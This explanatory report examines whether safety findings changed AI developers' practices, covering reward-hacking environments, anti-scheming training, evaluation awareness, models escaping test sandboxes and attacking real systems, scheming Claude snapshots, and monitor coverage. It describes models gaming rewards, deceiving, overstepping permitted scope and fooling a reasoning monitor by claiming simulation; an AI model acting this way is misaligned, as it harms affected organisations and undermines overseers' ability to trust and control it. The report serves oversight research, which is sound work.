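During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and restored them only after repairs. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They returned to a version from before the model learned these habits and changed the environments.

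Most of the records needed to credit a finding with a design change exist for the rollback: an earlier version, a described fault, a decision and a difference in training. But Anthropic does not give figures for how often the behaviour occurred afterwards. The finding also came from people watching the training run and did not require a safety case.

Anthropic then tested whether such repairs matter. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this extra training behaved much less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

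Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself isolates the effect of the flawed environments. The comparison probably exaggerates that effect, though, because an ordinary training run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. It supports the claim that reviewing environments makes models safer, but does not show how much safer the April freeze made any particular model.

The largest published before-and-after result comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers taught versions of two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert behaviour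 fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

The researchers doubted that training alone explained the drop in covert behaviour. The models often wrote that they thought they were being tested, and experiments showed that this belief reduced covert behaviour. If the trained o3 recognised 90% of the tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, its rate of covert behaviour in the rest would be 4%, still less than a third of the original 13%. To account for the whole drop, the model would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests. That share is high, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and nobody has measured how often this one did.

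The training is clearly linked to the finding, because the researchers designed it to reduce the behaviour they were measuring. How the trained models would behave in real use is less certain.

### Changes to safeguards

Government testers have prompted some of the quickest changes. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained the classifiers that screen requests.

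Both institutes also tested Anthropic's safeguards and found a weakness serious enough that Anthropic restructured the safeguard system to address the whole class of problem instead of patching only the reported case.

When a company repairs a specific flaw the day after testers report it, the report almost certainly prompted the repair. Such flaws are also easier to act on than most findings about a model's character, because engineers can often fix them in the software around the model without changing its parameters. However, the public accounts come from the companies, and they describe the repairs without measuring whether the new safeguards work better than the old ones.

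The incidents of summer 2026 led to broader changes. OpenAI's report that its models had escaped from a test environment prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, where it found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. In August, before METR had examined anything, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation when it noticed a set that the search had missed, and found the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

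Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and the riskier parts of reinforcement learning. Before restarting the tests, it added software that detects a model trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment has no internet connection, unless the test needs one. The link between the incidents and these changes is strong, because Anthropic gives the incidents as its reason and the measures address the fault that caused them.

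Anthropic also checked its new monitors against the incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because it also accepted Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation. Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it, because engineers who build a monitor in response to four incidents know what those incidents look like, just as SMIRK's developers would have known about the first road worker.

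### Changes to release decisions

Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found that it schemed and deceived at high rates when deception was useful. Apollo advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally", according to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*. Anthropic did not release that snapshot. It replied that the findings largely matched its own observations, and that the main cause was the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a problem Anthropic had not yet corrected.

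Apollo's advice was clear, but little evidence shows that it changed the release. Anthropic already knew about the problem and was still training the model. It released the final version under its stricter ASL-3 standard, but that standard deals mainly with weapons misuse and model theft. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final model. Without that retest, nobody can compare the two versions on Apollo's measure.

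Anthropic acted on its internal findings about the early snapshots, with mixed results. Some snapshots had adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because their training data included transcripts from Anthropic's published research on deception. Anthropic added measures that largely eliminated this. It also responded by turning a few dozen scenarios made with its auditing tool into training tasks, but saw no appreciable change even in the behaviours the tasks targeted.

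In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it without its usual cyber safeguards. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the incident to 26 July. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the cause was not a configuration error like the one behind Anthropic's other cases.

One of the measures Anthropic announced in August fits this case. When a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic and the outside tester will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope. Anthropic doesn't say which incident prompted the measure. In September it still planned to assess the transcripts from the institute's test, so its findings about why models misbehaved come from the other incidents.

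Anthropic has reconstructed another Mythos 5 incident from its own cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning behind the incident. Such reasoning had already been declining across its models, perhaps because of changes to training, so the lower rate can't be credited to the investigation.

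These incidents changed what Anthropic will consider in future release decisions. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution, a situation it had never tested before. The incidents had less effect on Mythos 5 itself. At the end of August, partners were still using it without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was drafting rules for those partners.

A slowdown at Anthropic in spring 2026 is harder to tie to a single finding. In early April Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. Anthropic acted on a general judgement that its exposure was growing faster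 than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The effort began before the July incidents, so they can't have prompted it. Anthropic also overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those in outside partners' test environments, where the incidents happened.

### Findings with little or no visible effect

Some of METR's objections remained unresolved after every revision. The 2025 report's argument depended on several conditions, including that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. The Opus 4.6 report omitted this condition, although one of the eight pathways concerned sabotage at other developers. METR called the omission a significant issue in its first review and had to repeat the objection in its second.

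METR had also recommended in October 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents, since a report of no incidents is convincing only if the search was thorough. A better search might have caught the January incident before August, though METR did not specifically mention test environments.

Anthropic's monitoring of its internal coding agents followed a similar course. In summer 2025 an automated supervisor checked about 10% of the agents' code edits and commands for most staff. In March 2026 METR was still recommending that Anthropic raise this from 10% to nearly 100%. By the end of August Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, but it presented this as a response to that summer's incidents. METR's advice may have made the decision easier, or the incidents alone may have prompted it within a month, after five months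 in which the advice had not.

Anthropic had also already described, in its system cards, milder forms of the biased reasoning and recklessness it found in the incidents. Claude Fable 5, for example, had talked itself into price-fixing during a business test after calling the practice unethical. As with the Nimrod's fatal hazard, the problem was documented before it caused an accident, but Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown how severe it could become.

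Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the rules for dismissing these warnings.

The broadest outside review so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It assessed the AI agents that these companies use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The assessment describes the risk at one point in time, so it does not show whether any of the four companies changed its models or safeguards. METR could find out by repeating the assessment with the same methods, if the companies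 grant the same access again.
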